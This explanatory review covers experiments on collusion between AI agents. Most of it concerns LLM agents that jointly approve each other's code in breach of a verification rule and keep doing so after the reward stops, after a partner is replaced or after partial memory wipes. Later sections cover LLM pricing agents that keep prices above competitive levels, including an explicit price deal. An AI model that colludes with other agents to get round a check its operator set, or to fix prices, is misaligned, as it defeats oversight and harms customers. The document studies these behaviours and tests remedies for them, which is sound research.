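When two AI agents have started breaking a rule together, their operator can remove the incentive, replace one of them or erase their memories. Cahyono tried all three in an October 2026 preprint, a single-author project with the research organisation Apart Research. In the main experiments, the agents collude when both approve work that a rule requires them to reject. A small pilot with pricing agents had a very different result.

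### Two agents that check each other's work

The game comes from Shi, Zhang and Yang, who used it earlier in 2026 to study how this kind of collusion begins. Two agents, called Alice and Bob, play a series of episodes with four steps:

1. Each agent tests a different piece of Python code against its specification and records whether it has a bug.
2. The agents describe their work to each other in two rounds of messages of up to 200 characters.
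3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. The program tells the agents what they earned and why, and each writes a private reflection.

The rule requires an agent to base its verdict on its partner's complete log, which records every tool the partner used. Logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit in the messages, so an agent can follow the rule only by rejecting its partner's work. But the agent earns 10 points if it judges its partner's work correctly, and another 10 if its partner judges the agent's work correctly. The work is usually sound, so accepting it usually earns points. Cahyono reports that Shi, Zhang and Yang saw collusion in 94 percent of runs across ten models.

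In price collusion, a seller that keeps its price high loses profit if its rival undercuts it. Here, an agent that accepts sound work earns its 10 points whatever its partner does, so neither agent needs the other's cooperation to profit from breaking the rule. Cahyono regards the rule-breaking as a reasonable adaptation at first and a problem only when it persists.

To study collusion that had already formed, Cahyono let pairs play with the reward until both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved the transcript. There are 45 of these histories, 15 each from GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Collusion took about six episodes to form with GPT-6-Luna, three with DeepSeek and nearly seven with Gemini. Cahyono then resumed each history many times, usually for five more episodes, and changed one thing each time. Continuations of the same history are identical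 up to the change, so how collusion began cannot explain a difference between them. The study has 1,325 runs.

The histories include only pairs that began to collude within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start might also stop more easily, so the results may overstate how persistent collusion is.

### After the reward stops

The table shows how often both agents accepted after each change.

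| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |

In 150 episodes per model, pairs that never received a reward never colluded. The reward was therefore necessary to start collusion in this game, but most pairs kept colluding without it. It made no difference whether they had agreed in their messages to accept each other's work or had started doing so without an agreement. The notice did lower GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate, but in only 8 of its 15 histories, so the drop could be chance (p = 0.11).

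The agents' system prompt, the standing instructions they receive before play begins, might have encouraged them to keep colluding. It told them to maximise total reward while complying with the rule, and to use past episodes to improve future ones. When Cahyono deleted this part for GPT-6-Luna, pairs still colluded in 59 percent of episodes.

The notice could also have been clearer. It said that rewards were no longer paid and that the verification protocol was unchanged, but not that the agents had been breaking the protocol. One DeepSeek agent reasoned: "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." It seems to have thought the protocol required it to accept. The message that named the violation had a much larger effect on GPT-6-Luna, lowering collusion in all 15 histories, but it had little effect on the other two models.

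The penalty is a weaker test than it seems, because the pair is still better off colluding. Each agent earns 20 points and loses 10 if both accept sound work, and earns nothing if both reject it. An agent also gains nothing by switching to rejection alone, since the penalty only cancels the 10 points for its own correct verdict. A larger penalty might have worked better.

Cahyono also checked whether the agents were just repeating whatever filled their transcripts. The histories were cut off before the first episode in which both agents accepted, so most of the verdicts in them were rejections. A new notice then allowed verdicts based on a summary. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so they could depart from their record at once. However, this notice explicitly permitted them to change, while the notice about the reward did not.

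The result may also depend on the task. In a pilot, GPT-6-Luna agents answered questions by searching a database instead of testing code. Five pairs that had begun colluding still colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward stopped without notice, about as often as with the reward. When told that the reward had stopped, they colluded in 1 of 25. The sample is small, but it is a reason to doubt that the 56 percent on code tasks would hold on other tasks, even for the same model.

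### Replacing one of the two agents

Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair by wiping its memory, and told neither agent about the change. With the reward stopped, the new agent rejected its partner's work every time, so no pair colluded. The remaining agent still accepted its partner's work in 73 percent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for Gemini. In another test, Cahyono told the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent that its partner was new and had no memory of earlier episodes. It still accepted 73 percent of the time, and none of its 146 explanations mentioned the replacement.

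Replacing one offender therefore ended the joint misconduct, but the other offender largely continued its own. The newcomer did not adopt the behavior from messages alone. An operator who counted only the episodes in which both agents accepted would conclude that the replacement had fully worked, even though the remaining offender was still approving work without the required evidence.

When the reward continued, newcomers also rejected at first, but many soon learned that accepting earned the reward. The next table shows how many pairs colluded in at least two of the five episodes after a replacement. For comparison, it also includes pairs of two new agents from the same histories.

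| Agent that stays | Newcomer | Share of verdicts in which the agent that stays accepts | Collusion re-forms, one agent new | Collusion re-forms, both agents new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna | 75% | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | 68% | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Gemini | 36% | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 99% | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | Gemini | 95% | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
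| DeepSeek | GPT-6-Luna | 100% | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 81% | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 92% | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Gemini | GPT-6-Luna | 79% | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

With GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, collusion returned much more often when one experienced agent remained. DeepSeek pairs colluded so quickly that the experiment could not detect any such effect.

Bringing in a different model did not prevent collusion either. Collusion re-formed in 69 of 90 cross-model runs, whereas it formed in 38 of 90 runs when both agents were new. The result depended heavily on the newcomer's model, because some models start accepting much sooner than others. In pricing, Keppo and colleagues likewise found that a larger model paired with a smaller one still set prices 21 percent above the competitive level.

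Collusion can return faster when one experienced agent stays, even if that agent teaches the newcomer nothing, because only one agent has to learn to accept instead of two. The GPT-6-Luna figures fit this explanation. Newcomers accepted in 40 percent of their verdicts beside an experienced partner and 31 percent beside another newcomer, but this difference was not consistent across histories. If the two agents' verdicts were independent, acceptance rates of 75 percent for the experienced agent and 40 percent for the newcomer would produce collusion in 30 percent of episodes, and the actual figure was 33 percent.

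There is some evidence that experienced partners influenced Gemini newcomers, which accepted 49 percent of the time with an experienced partner and 22 percent otherwise. The difference appeared in 13 of 15 histories. An experienced partner may have sent more persuasive summaries, or the newcomer may have learned more from being rewarded when its own work was accepted. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

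### Which memories keep collusion going

Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped, which amounts to replacing both, ended collusion in every history. Cahyono then tried deleting only one part of the transcript from both agents:

| Deleted when the reward stopped | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
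| Reasons given for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Collusion continued in eight of the nine partial deletions, though in two it fell sharply. No single part of the memory mattered most for all three models. Deleting the messages ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna but had no effect on DeepSeek. For Gemini, the effect depended on how collusion had begun. Pairs that had made an explicit agreement still colluded in 22 of 23 episodes after losing their messages, possibly because they had restated the agreement in their reasons for past verdicts. The other Gemini pairs colluded in 11 of 50 episodes.

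An operator who wants to be sure would therefore have to delete the whole record, including anything useful the agents may have learned. Deleting everything might not be necessary if the agents' memory is short. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only their last two episodes stopped colluding as soon as the reward stopped. Those that could remember five episodes colluded in 6 of the first 25 episodes and none of the next 25, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Pairs with the full transcript colluded in 72 percent of episodes throughout.

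This pilot qualifies the claim that collusion sustains itself. The pairs kept colluding for a while without the reward, but these recent, unrewarded examples of both agents accepting were not enough to sustain the behaviour. The agents needed to remember that accepting had once been rewarded. The main experiments gave every agent its complete history, which is probably close to the most favourable condition for persistence. Agents that summarise their history or look up only parts of it could behave differently.

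Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, transferred memories between agents instead of deleting them. They did not study collusion. Their fifty agents had written personalities and chatted on simulated social platforms without an assigned task. The researchers gave agents the memory of an agent with a strongly authoritarian personality, and also tried the reverse. Across 20 pairs, new memories moved an agent about 60 percent of the way toward the donor on behavioural tests. Swapping the written personality instead moved it almost as far.

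Alisch and colleagues swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents partway through a simulation. Each agent had a regular contact. In a copy of the simulation without the swap, one of these contacts sent her usual partner 574 messages over 24 hours. After the swap, she sent that agent none and began writing to the agent that now had her partner's memory. Contacts can evidently respond to what an agent remembers and how it behaves, even when its name stays the same.

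These results support the view that much of an agent's behaviour depends on its memory, although all 20 pairs used the same donor and the same model. They also suggest that an agent's instructions strongly influence its behaviour, so wiping its memory will not remove conduct that those instructions would produce again.

### When the agents can follow the rule

Cahyono's most effective change was to make the rule possible to follow. A notice told the agents that the character limit no longer applied and that they could send complete logs. Nearly all collusion ended immediately, without a monitor having to catch any agents. For the next three episodes, Bob's work contained a deliberate fault. Alice accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases across the three models, and agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

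The test shows that Alice had not fallen into the habit of accepting everything. But it introduced access to the logs and faulty work at the same time. Even without the logs, GPT-6-Luna agents in another pilot approved work in only 2 of the 27 cases where their partner admitted it might be wrong.

The same pilot suggests that the misconduct was quite narrow, not part of a general willingness to cheat for a partner. An auditor asked colluding agents whether they had received the complete log, and told them that their partner would lose 10 points if they honestly answered "no". They answered honestly all 60 times, although they had accepted 50 of the 60 pieces of work in those episodes. They also mostly followed a new rule that required their partner to quote one line of its test results.

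An equivalent repair is harder to identify in a market. The agents in this game broke a rule that prevented them from doing their job. A pricing agent that keeps prices high is doing what its owner asked, which is to maximise profit, so there is no faulty instruction to fix that would remove the motive.

### A small test with prices

Cahyono also ran a pilot in the standard market, in which five pairs of GPT-6-Luna sellers played for 30 periods with Fish and colleagues' profit prompt. Cahyono counted a period as collusive if both prices were between about 1.70, halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, and about 2.31, 20 percent above the monopoly price. Three of the five markets had two such periods and therefore counted as collusive. Prices in the other two stayed above the monopoly level.

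Cahyono then continued each of the three collusive markets for ten periods in three ways:

| Sellers replaced | Periods with both prices in the collusive range |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30 of 30 |
| One | 9 of 30 |
| Both | 1 of 30 |

Replacing agents appears to have ended collusion, but by pushing prices above the collusive range. The newcomers started near the price ceiling given in their prompt, which was above the monopoly price. Counting collusive periods would make this look like an improvement, even though customers paid more and sellers probably earned less.

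The pilot does not show where prices would have settled. The three original markets took 13, 21 and 23 periods to reach their second collusive period, but the newcomers had only ten. With more time, the newcomers might have reached the same range or competed. Cahyono concludes that the pilot was not a usable test because new agents did not start from competitive prices, whereas in the checking game they had started from rejection.

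A different model or prompt might provide a better starting point. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) ran the same market with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the volume prompt, the average price was below Nash. Garra measured these prices after 250 periods, so these agents may also have started with high prices. A useful replacement test would need to run long enough to show what two new sellers do by themselves.

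In a second market pilot, five buyers and five sellers traded in an auction, and the sellers could chat with each other. When Cahyono erased the sellers' memories and chat, they read the public record of past trades and asked the same price as before. Only one of the five sessions had started clearly above the competitive price, so the pilot provides little evidence about collusion. Still, it shows that a reset can fail when the information an agent needs to resume its old behaviour is available outside its memory.

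### How much the behaviour depends on the partner

Cahyono contrasts these agents with Q-learners, whose habits usually fit only one partner. The language-model agents learned a more general belief, that a summary is good enough evidence, and in Cahyono's view they could apply it to any partner.

The remaining agents' behaviour only partly fits this view. They kept accepting work from newcomers, even when told that their partner was new. But when the reward had stopped, GPT-6-Luna agents accepted 88 percent of the time beside their old partner and 73 percent beside a newcomer, while Gemini agents accepted 100 and 56 percent of the time. When the reward continued, the remaining GPT-6-Luna agents accepted in 75 percent of verdicts beside a newcomer of their own model but only 36 percent beside a Gemini newcomer. The agents may have kept the same belief and found some partners' summaries less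 convincing, or a partner that insisted on the rule may have reminded them of it.

The comparison also changes both the task and the type of agent. An agent in the checking game loses nothing if it keeps accepting alone. In a market, a seller that keeps its price high alone loses customers to its new rival, so it would have a reason to stop whether it was a Q-learner or a language model. The experiments are good evidence that a language-model agent can carry misconduct from one partner to the next, but much weaker evidence that high prices would persist after a seller is replaced, because the only direct test covered three markets for ten periods each.

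## Markets that mix different models and algorithms

Competing firms may buy their pricing software from different vendors and give it different objectives. If high prices depend on sellers behaving alike, this variety could protect customers without anyone replacing or resetting an agent. As a hint of this, Keppo and colleagues cite German petrol stations, whose profit margins rose only where all local rivals had adopted pricing software.

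Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether mixing models weakens collusion. Keppo and colleagues conclude that most differences between sellers weaken it. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) finds that mixing models from different vendors does not by itself reduce the sellers' profits. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) report that two different models divide a market between them about as readily as two identical ones. In all three experiments, each seller faces the same competitors throughout.

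### Pairs that differ in one respect

Keppo and colleagues used the standard duopoly and an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters (32B). They ran each pairing ten times. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods.

| Pair | Average price | Above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
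| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learner with a frozen table | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| 32B model and 14B model | 1.78 | 21% |

The experiment varies the agents' patience only through the prompt, which tells them to maximise discounted profit with a discount factor of either 0.95 or 0. The discount factor clearly affects prices, although Fish and colleagues had found that a milder instruction to prefer early profit did not. However, it may not work the way theory assumes. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, two agents with a discount factor of 0 charged about 1.05, barely above cost, and earned roughly a tenth of the Nash profit. A seller that cared only about current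 profit would have charged 1.47. The discount factor of 0 seems to have made this model price aggressively in general.

In the experiment, the price stayed 10 percent above the Nash level even though one of the sellers was short-sighted. In theory, one such seller should be enough to bring the price down to that level, because it always gains by undercutting. In a typical run, the patient seller held its price at about 1.65 and the short-sighted one charged about 1.60. The patient seller earns 0.26 at those prices and the short-sighted one earns 0.30, while each would earn 0.22 at the Nash price. The patient seller therefore gains from keeping its price up, even though its rival undercuts it in every period.

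Theory is also a poor guide to the result on unequal data. Keppo and colleagues extend the incentive condition to a rival that notices an undercut only with probability ρ. Collusion can then last if

δ ≥ (πᴰ − πᴹ) / [πᴰ − πᴹ + ρ(πᴹ − πᴺ)]

With the profits of the standard duopoly and δ at 0.95, a ρ of about 0.03 is enough to deter undercutting. The agent with less data could not see its rival's prices, but it would probably notice if its rival undercut the monopoly price, because its own sales would fall by about 40 percent. A failure to notice therefore probably does not explain the fall from 22 to 7 percent. A typical run suggests that the agents instead failed to find a high price together, which left no high price for a threat to sustain. In that run, the agent with less data chose 1.60 in the second period and stayed there, while its rival tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually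 settled at 1.55.

The tests with Q-learners are weaker evidence than they appear. The runs never settled, so the table lists the lower of the two sellers' final prices, and the average is at least as high. The Q-learner had also trained with another Q-learner before it was paired with the language model. Frozen Q-learners do badly with almost any new opponent, so the results may partly reflect the change of partner rather than the difference between the programs. The Q-learner's exploration faded a thousand times faster than in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, so it tried only about 250 random prices during training. The version that kept learning had 1,000 periods to adapt, while Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed about 40,000 to adapt to new partners. With better training and enough time, a Q-learner might learn to keep prices high with a language model.

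A difference in model size only slowed the agents down. A 32B model paired with a 14B model took 458 periods on average to settle, compared with 195 for two 32B models, and the mixed pair then charged almost the same price. The 32B and 14B models are less different than their sizes suggest, since DeepSeek derived both from the same larger model.

### What to compare a mixed pair with

Keppo and colleagues compare every mixed pair with two patient 32B agents, the most collusive of their two-seller markets. Against that baseline, making one seller short-sighted cuts the price increase over the Nash level by more than half. But two short-sighted agents charge the Nash price, so the average price of the patient and short-sighted pairs is 11 percent above Nash, almost exactly what the mixed pair charges. The short-sighted seller lowers the price, but there is no sign that the difference between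 the sellers lowers it further. If it doesn't, customers would be better off with two short-sighted sellers than with one of each.

The experiment did not pair two agents that both lacked their rival's prices, or two 14B models, so it can't settle this question for data access or model size. Less information does not necessarily mean lower prices. Arslan and colleagues found that several language models earned well above the Nash profit when neither seller's prompt contained the rival's price.

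The same problem arises with learning methods. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that tabular Q-learners reached collusive prices in every type of market it covers, while methods that build exploration into the pricing rule colluded less. Replacing a Q-learner with one of these methods could lower prices just because the new method is more competitive, whatever the other seller uses.

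Price and profit can also give conflicting measures of collusion, as in the follow-up with GPT-5 mini. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. The average fell to 2.00 when one agent was short-sighted and to 2.09 when one had less data. Collusion therefore looks weaker when measured as a percentage above the Nash price, but if both sellers charged exactly these averages, Δ would rise from 0.14 with two patient agents to 0.96 and 0.83 in the mixed pairs. The sellers would earn more at the lower prices because 2.31 is above the price that maximizes their joint profit. Each average comes from only five runs.

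### Adding more language-model sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five identical patient agents. They measure every price against the Nash price for two sellers, but the Nash price falls as sellers are added. The last column of the table uses the Nash price for the actual number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Increase over the two-seller Nash price | Increase over the market's own Nash price |
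|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

The corrected figures weaken the claim that having more sellers breaks up collusion. Four sellers charge about as much above their own Nash price as two do, though this is a smaller share of what they could gain. Five sellers never met the test for settling, but the test gets harder with each added seller because every pair of prices must be within 5 percent of each other, and five sellers make ten pairs. The price of 1.51 is the lowest of the five final prices, so the average was probably higher.

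The three sellers settled at exactly the monopoly price, which is surprising because adding a third seller made Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners less collusive. The difference may be a coincidence, since the monopoly price for three sellers is 2.00, a round number that language models might choose anyway. One agent justified the price in its notes by saying that competitors charged the same. With different costs, a habit of choosing round numbers might have produced a price well above or below the monopoly level.

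### Four models from four vendors

Lee put four sellers in the standard market and varied which models ran them. The models were the cheapest from four vendors: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each ran with as little reasoning as its vendor allowed. All received a record of the last 20 periods and the same prompt, a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt.

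There were eleven kinds of market: four with a single model, six with two sellers from each of two models, and one with a seller from each vendor. Each ran 20 times for 200 periods, and the results cover the last 50 periods. The expected values in the table are averages of the same models' results in single-model markets.

| Sellers | Δ | Expected Δ | Average price | Expected price | Runs that settled |
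|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | – | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | – | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | – | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | – | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 | 1 of 20 |
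| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 | 5 of 20 |

The choice of model strongly affected the outcome. Four Claude sellers usually agreed on a high price within 15 periods, while half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent cuts. GPT's Δ was negative because its sellers set their prices too high. In 14 of 20 runs their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and so many customers left that the sellers earned less than the Nash profit.

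Δ averaged 0.31 across all mixed runs and 0.40 in the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The three markets that paired Gemini with one other model earned more than expected, and the other four mixed markets earned less. Only the market with all four models was significantly below the single-model average, and that result is borderline. After a correction for testing seven mixed markets, one statistical test gives p = 0.049 and the other 0.117. Some results were also unstable. Gemini and GPT earned less than expected on the first day of the experiment and more than expected on the second.

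Lee concludes from these figures that mixing does not reduce collusion by itself, but the average price was below the expected price in all seven mixed markets. The differences were small in the markets without GPT, from 0.02 to 0.15. In the markets with GPT they ranged from 0.40 to 0.72, mainly because the other models kept the GPT sellers' prices from drifting so far above the monopoly price. These differences were not tested for statistical significance.

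Consumer surplus follows the same pattern. On a scale where 0 is the monopoly outcome and 1 is the Nash outcome, it was −0.11 in the GPT market, 0.21 in the Claude market, 0.85 when the two models were mixed and 0.94 with all four models. Variety looks much better for customers than the profit figures suggest, but much of the gain comes from one model that prices badly on its own. The gain also comes with constant price changes. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them, and in three of the Claude and GPT runs the average price fell below cost.

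### Why a single model can set the level

Prices in Lee's markets depend heavily on the sellers' opening prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. For the first 30 periods the sellers adjusted actively and prices fell. After that, Gemini and Claude sellers changed their prices in only 8 and 3 percent of periods, respectively, and markets usually stayed at the price they had reached. Four Gemini markets remained at 3.00 throughout, which the agents described in their notes as a stable cooperative outcome.

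Gemini raises the price in a market with DeepSeek because it starts high and stops cutting its price early, and DeepSeek settles near that price. Claude starts lower, and DeepSeek's frequent cuts pull Claude's price down further before it stops. When only one of four sellers runs Gemini, the other three have more influence on the price, and half of those markets ended near the Nash price.

Nothing here shows that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts. After period 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price only 22 percent of the time in the period after a rival undercut them, and Claude sellers 18 percent. Many of these undercuts were probably only a cent or two, so the agents might have reacted more strongly to a large one. Still, the high prices seem to last mainly because no one tries a large cut, even though a seller that dropped to 1.50 while its three rivals charged the monopoly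 price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

### Leaders and followers

In what economists call price leadership, one seller sets a high price and the others use it as a guide. In the usual models, the followers charge slightly less and sell more, so the leader raises profits for everyone but keeps the smallest share.

Lee found that in markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Under the demand formula, that six-cent difference gives each DeepSeek seller 27 percent more customers than each Gemini seller. DeepSeek sellers reached a Δ of 0.87 and Gemini sellers 0.59. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini therefore earned the least of the three models that collude, although it did the most to raise the price. With all four models in the same market,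 Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

The profits also suggest why such mixtures might last. When two sellers use Gemini, the other two earn more with DeepSeek (0.87) than with Gemini (0.72). When two use DeepSeek, the other two earn more with Gemini (0.59) than with DeepSeek (0.24). In both cases, the other two do better with the model their rivals are not using, even if that makes them the leaders. But real firms would switch one at a time, and Lee did not test markets with three sellers using one model and one using another.

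Keppo and colleagues also describe leaders and followers in their 32B and 14B pairs, though the roles are less clear. In a typical run, the larger model held its price at about 1.82 while the smaller one varied its price. Once the smaller model had settled between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger one dropped to 1.75. They call the larger model the leader because it set the range. But it ended up charging less than its rival, and at prices of 1.75 and 1.80 it earns about 15 percent more, so the seller that leads the market to a high price does not always earn less than the follower.

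Reinforcement learners can show a similar split. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs two neural-network methods. One estimates the value of each price, as a Q-learner does, and the other adjusts its pricing rule directly. The second generally charged less and earned more.

In a test by Andon Labs, three models from different companies ran competing vending machines and could email each other. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. The models made a deal even though they came from different companies, but this was explicit collusion, which none of the pricing experiments above allowed.

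### When sellers choose quantities

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied a market in which two firms decide how much of two goods to produce. The firms collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one good, and the researchers score this from 0 (no more division than in the Nash equilibrium) to 4 (severe). Without any rules against collusion, pairs of firms run by the same model scored 2.80 to 3.20, and pairs run by models from different vendors scored 2.93 to 3.60. Each figure is an average of 15 runs, and individual runs differed by about a point, so most of the differences between these averages mean little. There is no sign that mixing models from different vendors reduced collusion.

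This may be because each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival, which gives both an obvious way to divide the market. Two different models can work this out separately. Sellers in the standard pricing market have no such clue and have to find a common price by trial and error.

Quantity-setting sellers compete when one of them follows a competitive rule. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) found that language-model firms held back output and raised prices when they faced each other, but moved to the competitive level against a program that always calculated its most profitable reply to recent output. In markets with firms of different sizes, the larger language-model firms held back output while some of the smallest produced more than their Nash quantity, so the small firms benefited from the high price that the larger ones maintained.

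This result is stronger than the one for Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted seller, and one possible reason comes from economic theory. When a firm raises its price, a rival that cares only about current profit raises its own price somewhat too, so raising the price first can be profitable. But if a firm reduces its output, the same kind of rival produces more and takes much of the benefit, which gives a patient firm less reason to restrict output in a quantity-setting market. The short-sighted language model also competed less than it could have, charging 1.60 against a price of 1.65 when its most profitable reply was about 1.55.

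### Which kinds of variety have lowered prices

Prices fell most clearly when a seller was set up to compete, either by a prompt that made it short-sighted or by a rule that calculates the best reply. The lower price comes from how that seller behaves, and a market with more sellers like it would probably have even lower prices. Unequal access to data also lowered prices in the one pairing that tested it. Prices were lower too when language models faced Q-learners, but this could reflect poor training and too little time as much as any incompatibility between the two.

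Differences in size and vendor have less predictable effects. The sellers in those tests all had the same objective and information, so their instructions gave none of them more reason than the others to undercut. Mixing two sizes of DeepSeek model, or Gemini with Claude, produced a leader and a follower at a price close to the monopoly level. Mixing Claude with DeepSeek lowered prices somewhat. A regulator who knew only that the sellers used different vendors could not have predicted which of these outcomes would occur.

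The number of sellers using a different model may also matter. Prices stayed high with two Gemini sellers out of four, but not with one. Most of Keppo and colleagues' tests had only two sellers, so changing one seller's model changed half the market. These tests could therefore overstate the effect of variety in a market where one firm in ten uses different software. These results all come from a few inexpensive or older models and one or two prompts, and the ranking of the vendors is likely to change with their next releases.

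## Theorems about a market with one seller of a different kind

A theorem can cover a whole class of pricing rules, unlike an experiment, but only in a simplified market. Theorems about a single unusual seller seem to conflict, since in one model that seller lowers high prices and in another it causes them.

Most of these results concern a simpler market than the standard one. All sellers offer the same product. The seller with the lowest price serves every customer, and sellers that tie for the lowest price share the customers. Production costs nothing and customers will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and the Nash price is close to 0. The market price is the lowest price in each round, averaged over all rounds.

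### Regret and swap regret

A seller's regret is the extra profit it would have made by charging the best single price throughout, given the prices its rivals actually charged. Suppose prices move in steps of 0.1 and a seller plays four rounds:

| Round | Rival's price | Seller's price | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

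The seller earned 2.2. The best single price, 0.9, would have won only rounds 1 and 3 and earned 1.8, so the seller has no regret. But each time it charged 0.7, it could have charged 0.9 and still made the sale. Its swap regret is the most it could have gained by choosing a replacement for each price it used, which here is 0.4, from replacing 0.7 with 0.9 in both rounds.

A no-regret algorithm drives its average regret per round toward zero, whatever its rivals do. A no-swap-regret algorithm does the same for swap regret, a stricter measure. Both measures take rivals' prices as given, so they ignore retaliation. If everyone charges 1, a no-regret seller starts to undercut, even if a price war follows, because a slightly lower price would have won the whole market.

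When two sellers both use no-swap-regret algorithms, prices become competitive. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. The highest price in use cannot last, because a seller would have done better to replace it with a lower one. The same then applies to the next highest price, and so on down to the bottom of the price grid.

The weaker standard does not guarantee this. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that no-regret algorithms can sustain very high prices in a market with logit demand, although the simulation it shows ends at the Nash price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that many common no-regret methods do reach competitive prices when both sellers use them. Their upper bound on the time this takes grows so fast with the number of prices that it has more than 70 digits when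 there are 20 prices, though actual learning may be far quicker.

### One holdout among many agents

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies a market in which N sellers use AI agents. The agents' rules form an equilibrium of the repeated game, so no seller could noticeably raise its long-run profit by switching rules. Then one seller goes back to pricing by hand, which the paper models as a no-regret strategy. The other agents can react to that seller's prices, but only as their existing rules prescribe.

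Suppose the agents charge 1 until someone undercuts them, and 0 from then on. The holdout undercuts them, and the market price falls to 0. A milder threat would leave prices higher. Each seller earns 1/N when all share the market at a price of 1, so a threat to charge 1/N is enough to deter undercutting. If the agents use that threat, the holdout ends up charging just below 1/N and wins every sale.

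The price can stay somewhat higher than that, but there is a limit. The argument is simplest when the holdout is the seller that was earning least:

1. All sellers together earn at most 1 per round, so the holdout was earning at most 1/N.
2. The agents' rules were in equilibrium, so switching cannot have raised the holdout's profit noticeably.
3. The holdout has no regret, so no fixed price would have earned it much more than 1/N either. If it had always charged p, it would have earned p whenever all its rivals charged more than p. Their lowest price can therefore exceed p in at most a share 1/(Np) of rounds.

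With ten sellers, the rivals' lowest price can exceed 0.5 in at most 20 percent of rounds and 0.25 in at most 40 percent. Adding up these limits over all prices gives the highest possible average, where ln is the natural logarithm:

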